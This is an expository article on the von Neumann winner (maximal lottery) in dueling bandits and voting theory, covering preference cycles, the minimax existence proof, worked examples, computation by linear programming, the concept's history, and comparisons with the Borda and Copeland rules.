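# The von Neumann winner: choosing a policy when preferences are not transitive, and why it is hard to compute

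## Why may there be no single best option to learn?

A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over options that are known only through comparisons of two at a time. An option drawn at random from it has at least an even chance of beating any rival. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) named the concept in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, a machine learning paper on how a program can learn to act well from comparisons alone. They needed it because comparisons can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and these can leave no single option that beats all the others.

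The standard example is a search engine that has several ways of ordering the same documents for a query, and whose designers want to know which ordering serves users best. Clicks are poor evidence of absolute quality, since a user who clicks on the third result may have found it excellent or merely less bad than the first two, but they are better evidence of relative quality. So the engine mixes two candidate rankings into one list, shows it to a user, and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the document. The ranking with more credit wins. Such a comparison between two options is called a duel, and its outcome may differ from one user to the next.

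In 2009, Yisong Yue and colleagues turned the example into a formal problem called the dueling-bandits problem. In a bandit problem, a term borrowed from slot machines, a learner gets information only about the options it tries. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options in each round and observes only which one wins, so it doesn't find out whether both were good or both were bad.

The preference matrix P collects what there is to know about the duels. For two options a and b, the entry P(a,b) is twice the probability that a beats b, minus 1. If a wins 54% of duels against b, then P(a,b) = 0.08. An entry of 1 means that a always wins, an entry of -1 that it always loses, and 0 that the two are evenly matched. Because one side's win is the other's loss, P(b,a) = -P(a,b), and every option has a margin of 0 against itself. The learner starts out ignorant of the matrix and can only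 estimate its entries by holding duels. (Some authors subtract one half from the probability instead, which makes every margin half as large.)

An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on majority decisions in 1785. Its row in the matrix has a positive margin against every option except itself. There can be at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the obvious option to learn, and most early work on dueling bandits assumed that there was one.

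A small change in the preferences between two options can break the assumption that a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, exists. *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, a 2018 survey by Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, gives a table of six options in which A beats each of the others with a probability between 0.53 and 0.61. It then lowers A's probability of beating C from 0.54 to 0.48 and leaves the other pairs unchanged. Now A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The other three options still lose to A, B and C, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner.

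How a learning algorithm behaves in that situation depends on its assumptions. Interleaved Filter, one of the first two methods for the problem, requires a complete order of the options from best to worst, plus conditions on the sizes of the margins. One of these conditions is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a ranks above b and b above c, then a's margin over c is at least as large as both a's margin over b and b's margin over c. This is a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. In another of the survey's tables, A beats B by 0.06, B beats C by 0.06, and A beats C by only 0.04, which violates the condition even though A still beats every other option.

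Interleaved Filter does a kind of hill-climbing. It runs duels between a reference option and the rest, discards the options that lose, and switches to a new reference when an option beats the current one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the algorithm starts from A and finishes the duel with B first, it discards B. C then beats A and becomes the reference with no rivals left, so the algorithm chooses C, even though B would have beaten it. If it had started from B and discarded C first, it would have chosen A. More data would not help, because the algorithm is looking for a single best option and a cycle has none.

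### How consistent people produce a cycle

Nobody has to be confused for this to happen. Take three people. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. A duel between two options consists of picking one of the three people at random and asking which option they prefer. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each of these duels goes the same way with probability 2/3, so every margin in the cycle is 1/3:

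| Margin of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | -1/3 |
| B | -1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | -1/3 | 0 |

Each person has a favourite, but a different pair of people forms the majority in each comparison. The person who ranks A first is in the majority that prefers A to B and the one that prefers B to C, but the other two outvote them by preferring C to A.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the same three rankings with groups of any size. The cycle persists as long as each group makes up less than half the population. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, in the order above, A beats B by 0.40, B beats C by 0.50, and C still beats A by 0.10.

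A cycle also means that no score can agree with every majority. If A scored higher than B, and B higher than C, then A would score higher than C, even though the majority prefers C to A. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the converse, that leaving ties aside, such a score exists whenever the preferences contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough to tell whether there is a cycle.

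*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compare methods that fit a score to each competing AI agent with a method that allows for cycles. With a single voter, whose preferences were transitive by construction, a good score-based method did about as well as the one that allows for cycles. With three or more voters, the score-based methods did worse.

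A single person who judges by several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone compares three flats on price, size and location, and prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three. If the criteria rank the flats the way the three people ranked A, B and C, this person's preferences form a cycle for the same reason, with criteria in place of voters. Identifying the user and serving each person separately removes the cycle among voters, but not the cycle within one person's preferences.

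Cycles can arise without any judges, as nontransitive dice show. Suppose one die carries the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a second carries 1, 6 and 8, and a third carries 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The higher roll wins. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The cycle arises because each comparison records only which number was higher, not by how much. An observer who could read the numbers would see that all three dice average 5. A learner that sees only the winners has a matrix in which each die beats the next by a margin of 1/9, and it cannot tell from that matrix whether the cycle came from dice, voters or criteria.

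### How often preferences cycle

A matrix can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, three of which beat each other in a circle, while the fourth beats all three with probabilities of 0.51 to 0.53 and is therefore the Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, however, a missing Condorcet winner does imply a cycle. Every option then loses to some other option, so one can start anywhere and keep moving to an option that beats the current one until an option repeats. The frequency of cycles is therefore an upper bound on how often the Condorcet winner is missing, and sometimes a very loose one.

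With three options and no ties, there is no single best option exactly when the population's preferences form a cycle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population can be divided among those rankings in any proportions. When Liu and colleagues sampled these proportions uniformly at random, about 6% of the samples produced a cycle. That is a share of all possible populations, so the chance of a cycle in a real population can differ. Cycles hardly occur when members mostly agree, but a population split into three camps of similar size may well have one.

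The number of options matters much more. Liu and colleagues also consider a fixed number of people, at least three, who each rank n responses independently, with every ranking equally likely. Voting theorists call this assumption impartial culture. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 - c₁e^(-c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√n with three people and roughly as 1/n with many people, ignoring logarithmic factors. With three people, having a hundred times as many responses therefore makes a Condorcet winner about ten times rarer.

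Few people rank answers uniformly at random, and the same paper extends both results to the Luce model, in which some responses can be better liked than others. Each response has a weight. A person builds a ranking by drawing the first response with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing the second the same way from those that remain, and so on. The limits still hold if all weights stay between two fixed positive bounds.

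The argument depends heavily on that proviso. Suppose the largest weight is ten times the smallest and there are 1,000 responses. Then even the most popular response has just under a 1% chance of being any given person's first choice, and that chance keeps falling as the number of responses grows. This is realistic for a request for a poem or a holiday plan, which has many acceptable answers and none far better than the rest, but not for a sum, where every added response beyond the one right answer is wrong. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect cycles among large sets of comparable responses, and much less reason to expect them where quality differs sharply.

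Search engines provide more concrete evidence. Dudík and colleagues drew random subsets of various sizes from the 136 rankers that come with MSLR, a research dataset for web search. They compared the rankers by mixing their results into one list, as in the opening example, and simulating the clicks of a user looking for general information on a broad topic. They considered this more realistic than an earlier experiment by Zoghi and colleagues, in which an idealised user examined every document on the list. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew, and Dudík and colleagues concluded that the assumption that such a winner exists was too unreliable to build on.

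This experiment is relevant because it looks for missing Condorcet winners among rankers that nobody designed to form cycles. Its weakness is that the clicks came from a single model of user behaviour rather than from people, so disagreement between people with different tastes can hardly have caused the cycles. Presumably they arose because each ranker did well on some queries and badly on others, which is closer to the dice example than to the voters. Real disagreement between users could make Condorcet winners less common, but the experiment does not measure that.

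Pásztor and colleagues measured how often cycles arise when answers are judged on several criteria. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators rated chatbot answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a scoring model for each attribute and treated the five attributes as voters, counting simpler answers as better on complexity and shorter answers as better on verbosity. For each prompt they took 20 answers, five from each of four language models, and compared every pair. The preferences contained a cycle on 57% of the prompts.

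Twenty answers form 1,140 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to put a prompt among the 57%. About a third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles, while 2.5% had a thousand or more. These counts don't show how many prompts lacked a Condorcet winner. The scoring models were also rather weak. On held-out data they agreed with the human ratings between 59% and 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their errors cannot create a cycle within one attribute, because each attribute ranks the answers by score. But the errors can easily make the attributes disagree with each other more than the annotators did, which would raise the 57%. The figure is best read as showing that five sensible criteria can conflict often enough to matter.

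Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, showing a model two answers and asking which is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two such judges on the instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. For each of four sets of three chatbots, the study counted the instructions on which a judge's three pairwise verdicts were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three chatbots were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, whichever chatbots it compared.

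A judge that decided each of three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle in two of eight cases, or 25%. The weaker judge's rate was close to that, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it could not tell the answers apart and fell back on biases, such as favoring whichever answer came first. That bias still contributed even though they had shown every pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts to limit it. Many of the cycles in such counts therefore come from the judge's errors rather than from circular preferences.

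Better judges seem to make fewer of these errors. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 0.020 for labels that GPT-4o produced on Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers, and finds less intransitivity with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. However, letting the judge reason step by step made its pairwise verdicts both more accurate and more intransitive. All these judges are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current models.

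Averaging can also make cycles disappear. When Xu and colleagues pooled GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions to compare 20 chatbots, they found no cycles, though a few appeared when they showed each pair in only one order. The rate of cycles on single prompts is therefore not a reliable guide to the rate among whole systems, or vice versa.

Evidence of cycles in human preferences is limited. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which shows that cycles occur in real-world data but not how often. Their own theorems don't settle how often cycles occur in elections, which have few candidates and many voters. Cycles might be rarer in an electorate than among random rankings because voters' preferences can have a shared structure. If an odd number of voters each rank the candidates by distance from their own position on a single left-right line, the median voter's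 favourite beats every other candidate, so no cycle can form at the top. Opinions about chatbot answers or search results don't fall along any obvious line of that kind.

### Duels as a game

A learner cannot know in advance whether its matrix has a Condorcet winner, so it needs a goal that makes sense either way. Game theory provides the terms for defining one. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose at the same moment, and a win is worth 1, a loss -1 and a tie 0. Choosing rock every time is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move, and the player picks at random according to those probabilities. The best response to a strategy is whatever scores highest against it on average. Against constant rock, the best response is paper, which wins every round. Against a player who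 chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response but averages only 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4 per round. Against a player who gives all three moves equal probability, every response averages exactly 0, so an opponent gains nothing by knowing the strategy.

Any preference matrix defines a game of this sort. Two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, the two options are compared in a duel, and the player who named a receives P(a,b) on average from the player who named b. If the players draw their options from distributions w and u, the first player's expected payoff is the sum of w(a)P(a,b)u(b) over all pairs of options. The game is symmetric because both players have the same options and swapping their places only flips the sign of the payoff. The table for the three voters is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1/3,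 with A as rock, B as scissors and C as paper. Drawing A, B or C with equal probability therefore gives an expected margin of 0 against each of them. Every preference matrix, whatever cycles it contains, has some distribution that no option beats on average.

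## What is a von Neumann winner, and why does one always exist?

A distribution that no option beats on average is a von Neumann winner. The definition that Dudík and colleagues give has one inequality for each possible opponent. Let w(a) be the probability of drawing option a. Then w is a von Neumann winner of the preference matrix P if

Σₐ w(a)P(a,b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

The sum in the inequality is the expected margin when an option drawn from w duels a fixed opponent b. Since the sum is at least 0 for every b, w has at least an even chance of beating any single option. Randomising doesn't help the opponent, because w's margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against the options in the mixture, all of which are at least 0.

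The guarantee holds on average over the random draw, so the option drawn may still lose. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third is a von Neumann winner, but when the draw gives rock, paper beats it. The opponent may therefore know the probabilities but must choose before seeing the result.

### Why there is always one

Suppose the first player has to announce a distribution w, and the second player then replies with the distribution u that is worst for the first. The largest expected margin that the first player can guarantee under these rules is

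L = max over w of min over u of Σ w(a)P(a,b)u(b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. If the second player has to announce u instead, and the first player replies, the lowest margin to which the second can hold the first is

U = min over u of max over w of the same sum.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Any distribution has an expected margin of 0 against itself. When both players draw from w, the pair (a,b) is as likely as the pair (b,a), and their margins cancel because P(b,a) = -P(a,b). Pairs in which both players draw the same option contribute 0.
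2. Whatever w the first player announces, the second can copy it and hold the margin to 0. The first player can therefore never guarantee more than 0, so L ≤ 0.
3. Whatever u the second player announces, the first can copy it and get 0. The second player can therefore never hold the first below 0, so U ≥ 0.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that L = U in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, provided that the players may randomise. Since L is at most 0 and U is at least 0, both are 0.

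Some distribution attains the maximum, because the guaranteed margin varies continuously with w and the set of distributions is closed and bounded. That distribution has an expected margin of at least 0 against every opponent, so it is a von Neumann winner.

Only the last step needs randomisation, and it fails if each player must choose a single option. In the three-voter cycle, whatever option the first player announces, another beats it by 1/3, so the first player can guarantee only -1/3. By the same reasoning, the second player can hold the first only to 1/3. These two values become equal when the players can randomise over the options.

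The argument also works by contradiction. Suppose some matrix had no von Neumann winner, so that every distribution had an opponent that beat it. L would then be negative, and by the minimax theorem U would be negative too. A single distribution u would therefore beat every distribution, including itself, but step 1 shows that no distribution can beat itself.

The proof requires only that P(b,a) = -P(a,b) and that the number of options is finite, so it applies wherever the margins come from. With infinitely many options, a von Neumann winner may not exist. For example, suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. For any distribution over the whole numbers, an opponent can name a number so high that a draw from the distribution will almost certainly be lower, so no distribution is a von Neumann winner.

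Step 1 also implies that a von Neumann winner exactly ties with every option in its support, meaning the options to which it gives positive probability. Its margin against itself is 0, and that margin is an average of its margins against the options in its support. None of these margins is negative, so they must all be 0. Therefore, only options outside the support can lose to it.

### A cycle with unequal margins

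With equal margins, as among the three voters, the winner of a three-option cycle gives each option a third. Unequal margins change the weights in an unexpected way. Suppose that a beats b by 0.6, b beats c by 0.2, and c beats a by 0.2:

| Margin of row over column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| b | -0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | -0.2 | 0 |

The von Neumann winner draws a with probability 0.2, b with probability 0.2, and c with probability 0.6. To check this, multiply each column by the weights and add:

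- against a: 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (-0.6) + 0.6 × 0.2 = -0.12 + 0.12 = 0
- against b: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × (-0.2) = 0.12 - 0.12 = 0
- against c: 0.2 × (-0.2) + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = -0.04 + 0.04 = 0

The weights follow from a general rule. Let x = P(a,b), y = P(b,c) and z = P(c,a), all positive. The definition then requires three things:

- against a: z·w(c) ≥ x·w(b)
- against b: x·w(a) ≥ y·w(c)
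- against c: y·w(b) ≥ z·w(a)

Dividing the first line by xz, the second by xy and the third by yz turns them into a single chain:

w(a)/y ≥ w(c)/x ≥ w(b)/z ≥ w(a)/y.

The chain ends where it began, so all its terms are equal. The weights of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio y : z : x, which makes each option's weight proportional to the margin between the other two. Any von Neumann winner of the cycle must satisfy this chain, so this is the only one.

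Surprisingly, c gets three times the weight of a, even though a has by far the biggest win and c wins one duel by 0.2 and loses the other by 0.2. The weights are chosen only so that no opponent has an advantage, not to reward good results. If the opponent names b, draws of a gain and draws of c lose, but a beats b so heavily that a little of a makes up for a lot of c. If the opponent names a, each draw of b loses 0.6 and each draw of c gains only 0.2, so the mixture needs three parts of c for every part of b.

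An option's probability can fall when it does better against another option. If a's margin over b rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the ratio becomes 0.2 : 0.2 : 0.8, and a's probability falls from 20% to about 17%. In an election, a voter who moves a candidate up the ballot can therefore reduce that candidate's chance of winning, which may count against using the von Neumann winner as a voting method.

The rule's probabilities can also differ greatly from the shares of first choices. In the earlier population with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, the von Neumann winner gives 50% to A, 10% to B and 40% to C, although more people rank B first than C. B's weight is small because C beats A by only 0.10.

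Rivest and Shen (2010) work through an election with a fourth candidate in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*. Among 100 voters, A beats B by 20 votes, B beats C by 40, and C beats A by 20, while everybody ranks D last. A, B and C get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as the rule predicts, and D gets none. Replacing D with A in any lottery would improve its margin against every opponent, so any lottery that includes D can be beaten.

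### When there is only one winner

If a Condorcet winner c exists, always drawing c is the only von Neumann winner. It meets the definition because c has a positive margin against every other option and a margin of 0 against itself. Any distribution that sometimes draws another option fails the definition because its expected margin against c is negative: the other options all have negative margins against c, and the draws of c contribute 0.

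This holds even when the other options form a cycle. In the earlier example of four responses from Liu and colleagues, the response outside the cycle gets probability 1, however narrow its wins. Conversely, a single option can be a von Neumann winner by itself only if it beats or ties every other option. So if there are no ties, the von Neumann winner is randomised exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

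Ties allow more than one von Neumann winner. If all options are evenly matched, every distribution over them is a von Neumann winner. If two options are identical, a von Neumann winner can divide their combined probability between them in any proportion. Any mixture of two von Neumann winners is also one, because its margin against each option is a weighted average of two margins that are at least zero.

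A tie can create a whole range of von Neumann winners, as a change to the worked cycle shows. If a's margin over b stays at 0.6 and b's margin over c stays at 0.2, while c's margin over a shrinks from 0.2 towards 0, the weights approach 25% on a, 0% on b, and 75% on c. When a and c tie exactly, every distribution that puts at least 25% on a and the rest on c is a von Neumann winner. Once a beats c by any amount, a is a Condorcet winner and its weight jumps to 100%.

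A learner that only has estimates of the margins may therefore get the weights badly wrong when two options are close, but the effect on performance is limited. If each estimated margin is within ε of the true one, any expected margin computed from the estimates is also within ε of its true value. A von Neumann winner of the estimated matrix then loses to no option by more than ε in expectation, so it is an approximate winner to within ε and has at least a 1/2 - ε/2 chance of winning against any opponent. In the example, if option a narrowly beats c but the learner estimates that c narrowly beats a, it will put 75% on c instead of nothing, but no opponent can take much advantage of the mistake.

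Exact ties are rare if the margins can take any value. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that populations with more than one von Neumann winner are negligible, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change to any of them can leave only one.

Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, prove that the equilibrium is unique when every off-diagonal entry of the payoff matrix is an odd integer. This applies to elections with an odd number of voters who all give strict rankings. Each margin, counted in votes, is the number of voters minus twice the number on the losing side, so it is always odd and the election has exactly one von Neumann winner.

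With an even number of voters, elections with more than one von Neumann winner can be fairly common. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with 100 voters and five candidates, placing everyone at random on a sphere and having voters rank the candidates by distance. About 77% of the elections had a unique winner. Cases with several winners are negligible among all possible proportions of voters, but a small electorate can produce only some of those proportions.

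### How many options the winner uses

Apart from special cases such as ties, a von Neumann winner mixes an odd number of options. It cannot mix just two options if one beats the other, because the stronger option would beat the mixture. More generally, every option in the mixture must tie exactly with the mixture as a whole, which gives one equation per option with 0 on the right-hand side. Because P(b,a) = -P(a,b), these equations always have a solution other than all zeros when the number of options is odd, but normally have none when it is even.

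*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) gives the probability that a particular set of options is the support of the optimal strategy in a random game, when the payoffs come from a symmetric distribution that meets a regularity condition. With n options, the probability is 1/2^(n-1) for each set of odd size and 0 for each set of even size. With three options, the support is therefore equally likely to be any one of the single options or all three in a cycle, each with probability 1/4. This matches the 25% rate of cycles from a judge that decides by tossing coins.

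In such games, every odd-sized set of options is equally likely to be the support, so the average support has n/2 options, or ten out of 20. Preferences with some structure give far smaller supports. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices from their search rankers and found none whose von Neumann winner used more than five rankers. The vast majority used one or three, and fewer than 0.03% used five. Brandl and colleagues cite election simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which the average support had fewer than four alternatives, with up to 30 available. These results suggest that a von Neumann winner usually uses only a handful of options, although it can in principle spread its probability over all of them.

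### Finding the winner of a small matrix

For more than three options there is no rule as simple as the one for a cycle, but a computer can find a von Neumann winner by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities w(a) and a number v, the margin that w guarantees:

- maximise v
- subject to Σₐ w(a)P(a,b) ≥ v for every option b
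- with w(a) ≥ 0 for every option a, and Σₐ w(a) = 1.

The existence proof shows that the best v is 0, so any other answer indicates a mistake in the matrix or the program. One can also set v to 0 from the start and find any w that satisfies the constraints.

Rivest and Shen use a standard variant without v. Add a constant k to every margin so that all entries are positive, then find non-negative numbers q(a) with the smallest possible sum such that Σₐ q(a)(P(a,b) + k) ≥ 1 for every b. Multiplying each q(a) by k gives the probabilities. (Anyone who copies the program from their draft of April 2010 should note that it has the matrix on the wrong side of the unknowns. Taken literally, it finds a distribution that every option beats or ties, and in their own example it would elect D, whom everybody ranks last.)

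If there are several von Neumann winners, the linear program may return any of them. Rivest and Shen propose choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This choice is always unique, and standard quadratic programming software can find it. In the example where a and c tie, this rule gives each 50%.

With K options, the program has to find K probabilities and check them against K opponents, so ordinary software can easily handle hundreds of options. It needs the margin for every pair of options, which means 190 margins for 20 options. The approach becomes impractical when the options are policies (rules that choose an action for every situation), because there can be exponentially many of them.

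### Where the idea and its names come from

The idea is about fifty years older than the name "von Neumann winner". Brandl and colleagues trace it to Germain Kreweras, who considered such lotteries in 1965. Fishburn proposed them independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984) and studied them in more detail. He wanted to use pairwise votes to construct a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery". Voting theorists usually call this a maximal lottery.

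Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries by political scientists in 1992, economists in 1993, mathematicians in 1995 and computer scientists in 2010. The computer scientists, Rivest and Shen, thought of the players as competing voting systems. Each system names a winner for the same ballots, and the better system is the one whose winners voters prefer on average. In their draft of April 2010, Rivest and Shen wrote that the method appeared to be new, but that they would be surprised if it were, given how much work existed on voting. In the published version, they present it as a special case of Fishburn's maximal lotteries.

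These versions do not all use the same payoffs. Kreweras counted only who wins each comparison, so a majority of 51% counted as much as one of 99%. Rivest and Shen used the margins, and Fishburn allowed either approach, along with others in between. In the worked cycle, counting only wins and losses gives each option a probability of one third, whereas using the margins gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The von Neumann winner uses the margins, so it is the same as a maximal lottery only when the maximal lottery also uses them.

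In 1993, the economists Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton also counted only wins and losses. They studied a game without ties in which each player names an option, and the player whose option wins the comparison takes one point from the other. They showed that this game has a unique equilibrium and called its support, the set of options with positive probability, the bipartisan set. The term does not cover the probabilities themselves. In a later paper they applied the same kind of game to political parties choosing their platforms.

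Dudík and colleagues presented the von Neumann winner as a new solution concept in 2015, naming it after von Neumann, whose theorem guarantees that it exists. They did not cite Kreweras, Fishburn, or Rivest and Shen. The name spread through research on dueling bandits, and later papers connected the concept to the earlier work. Ma and colleagues (September 2026) treat "von Neumann winner" and "maximal lottery" as two names for the same solution. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting methods to the comparison of AI agents, uses the older term, "maximal lottery", and credits Kreweras and Fishburn.

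A third name is the Nash equilibrium of the preference game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If both players draw from a von Neumann winner, each has an expected margin of 0 and neither can raise it by switching strategy alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, any strategy in an equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner. The term "minimax winner" is also used, but it is easy to confuse with the minimax voting rule, which picks the single option whose worst defeat is smallest.

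## Is it the right winner when preferences cycle?

Under several other definitions, every preference matrix also has at least one winner, and that winner is a single option, which is simpler to use than a distribution. The Borda winner is the option with the best chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. The random-walk winner is the option where a walker spends the most time in the long run, if the walker moves from option b to option a with a probability proportional to a's chance of beating b.

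Dudík and colleagues give a matrix of five options on which all three rivals disagree with the von Neumann winner:

| Margin of row over column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.95 |
| 2 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | -0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | -0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.95 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |

Option 4 has the highest score under each of the rival definitions (the Borda figures count a duel between an option and itself as even):

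| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland: options beaten | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Borda: chance against a random opponent | 45.5% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 44.5% |
| Random walk: share of time | 19.8% | 21.2% | 20.4% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Von Neumann winner: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

But option 1 wins three out of four duels against option 4. The von Neumann winner picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each, so it never picks option 4. Each of these three options beats one of the other two by 0.5 and loses to the other by 0.5, so the mixture ties with each of them. It beats option 4 by (0.5 - 0.2 - 0.2)/3, or about 0.03, and option 5 by (-0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.02.

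Option 4 wins 54% of its duels against a random opponent, while the von Neumann winner wins only 50.5%, so someone who expects to meet all five options equally often should prefer option 4. But option 4's lead depends on which options are included. If we remove option 5, option 1 becomes the Borda winner, even though option 5 had the lowest score. The von Neumann winner stays the same because it never picks option 5 and still wins at least half its duels against each remaining option.

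Such disagreements seem uncommon in practice. In the matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from their search rankers, the support of the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner more than 99.9% of the time, and usually all of them. The Borda winner is also practical, because a learner can estimate an option's score simply by matching it against random opponents. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) uses the Borda winner as the target in a setting where an adversary can change the preferences from round to round.

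### What duplicates do

Copies of an option can distort the rival rules' results even more than a weak option can. Dudík and colleagues consider three options, a₁, a₂ and a₃, that beat all K other options. a₁ always beats a₂, a₂ always beats a₃, and a₃ always beats a₁. Each has K + 1 wins, so all three are Copeland winners, and the von Neumann winner gives each a probability of 1/3.

If we add a₀, an exact copy of a₁, then a₃ beats both copies and has K + 2 wins, while a₁ and a₂ still have K + 1, so a₃ becomes the only Copeland winner. If ties count as well as wins, a₃ has the same score as the two copies. If losses are subtracted from wins, a₃ is again the only winner. Under all three ways of counting, a₂ is no longer a winner, even though the only new option is a copy of an existing one. The von Neumann winner still gives a third to a₂ and a third to a₃, and the two copies share the remaining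 third in any proportion.

The Borda winner is at least as easy to change. In the five-option matrix, adding one copy of option 1 makes option 3 the Borda winner. Adding a second copy makes option 5 the winner, although it was previously the worst of the five, because it beats option 1 by a large margin. Anyone who can add copies to the list can therefore influence the result.

A von Neumann winner is still a von Neumann winner after an option is copied, because its definition has one inequality per opponent and the copy only repeats an inequality that already holds. If the new option is a near-copy, with margins that differ from an existing option's by at most δ, the old von Neumann winner loses to it by at most δ.

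This matters most when the options are policies. A policy class might consist of all decision trees up to a certain size, and many different trees choose the same action in every context, for example because they run the same tests in a different order. The number of copies depends on how somebody wrote down the class, not on how good the policies are. Borda scoring would give more weight to opponents that can be written in more ways.

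### The axiomatic case

Voting theorists often judge rules by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and checking which ones meet them. Brandl and colleagues did this for the von Neumann winner, and three of their conditions matter here.

Condorcet-consistency demands that an option that beats every other option gets probability 1.

Reinforcement, which Brandl and colleagues call population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the merged group be willing to choose it too. The von Neumann winner meets this condition because the merged group's margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins. If a lottery's expected margins are at least zero in both groups, they are also at least zero in the merged group. For a search engine, this means that a mixture of rankings that is unbeaten among users in each of two countries is also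 unbeaten among all of them together.

Independence of clones requires that adding or removing clones not change the probabilities of the other options. Options are clones if every voter ranks them with no other option in between. They need not be exact copies, since voters may prefer one clone to another. Without independence of clones, a party could change its rivals' chances by running several similar candidates.

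| Rule | Condorcet-consistency | Reinforcement | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | no | yes | no |
| Copeland | yes | no | no |
| Random dictatorship | no | yes | yes |
| Von Neumann winner | yes | yes | yes |

Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite, is a serious proposal. The conflict between the first two columns goes back to the eighteenth century, when Borda and Condorcet disagreed about how to count votes. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule without randomisation can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and reinforcement. Brandl and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, no such rule can satisfy both reinforcement and independence of clones.

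Randomisation removes both conflicts, and the main theorem states that the von Neumann winner is the only rule that satisfies both reinforcement and composition-consistency. Composition-consistency is a stronger version of independence of clones that also requires clones to divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. For example, suppose A, B and C form a cycle with equal margins, and A comes in three versions that also form a cycle with equal margins. Then B and C each get probability 1/3, and each version of A gets 1/9. A second version of the theorem replaces composition-consistency with ordinary independence of clones plus Condorcet-consistency.

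The background conditions are that a single voter choosing between two options gets the preferred one, that the outcome varies continuously in a suitable sense, that a mixture of two acceptable lotteries is also acceptable, and that the rule nearly always selects just one lottery. The proof first shows that the axioms force majority rule when there are two options. It then supposes that, for some electorate, a rule chooses a lottery that can be beaten, and constructs a region of electorates in which the rule accepts an even lottery over several options. Some of those electorates also have a Condorcet winner, which the rule must accept too. The rule would then select more than one lottery throughout a region, which violates the last background condition.

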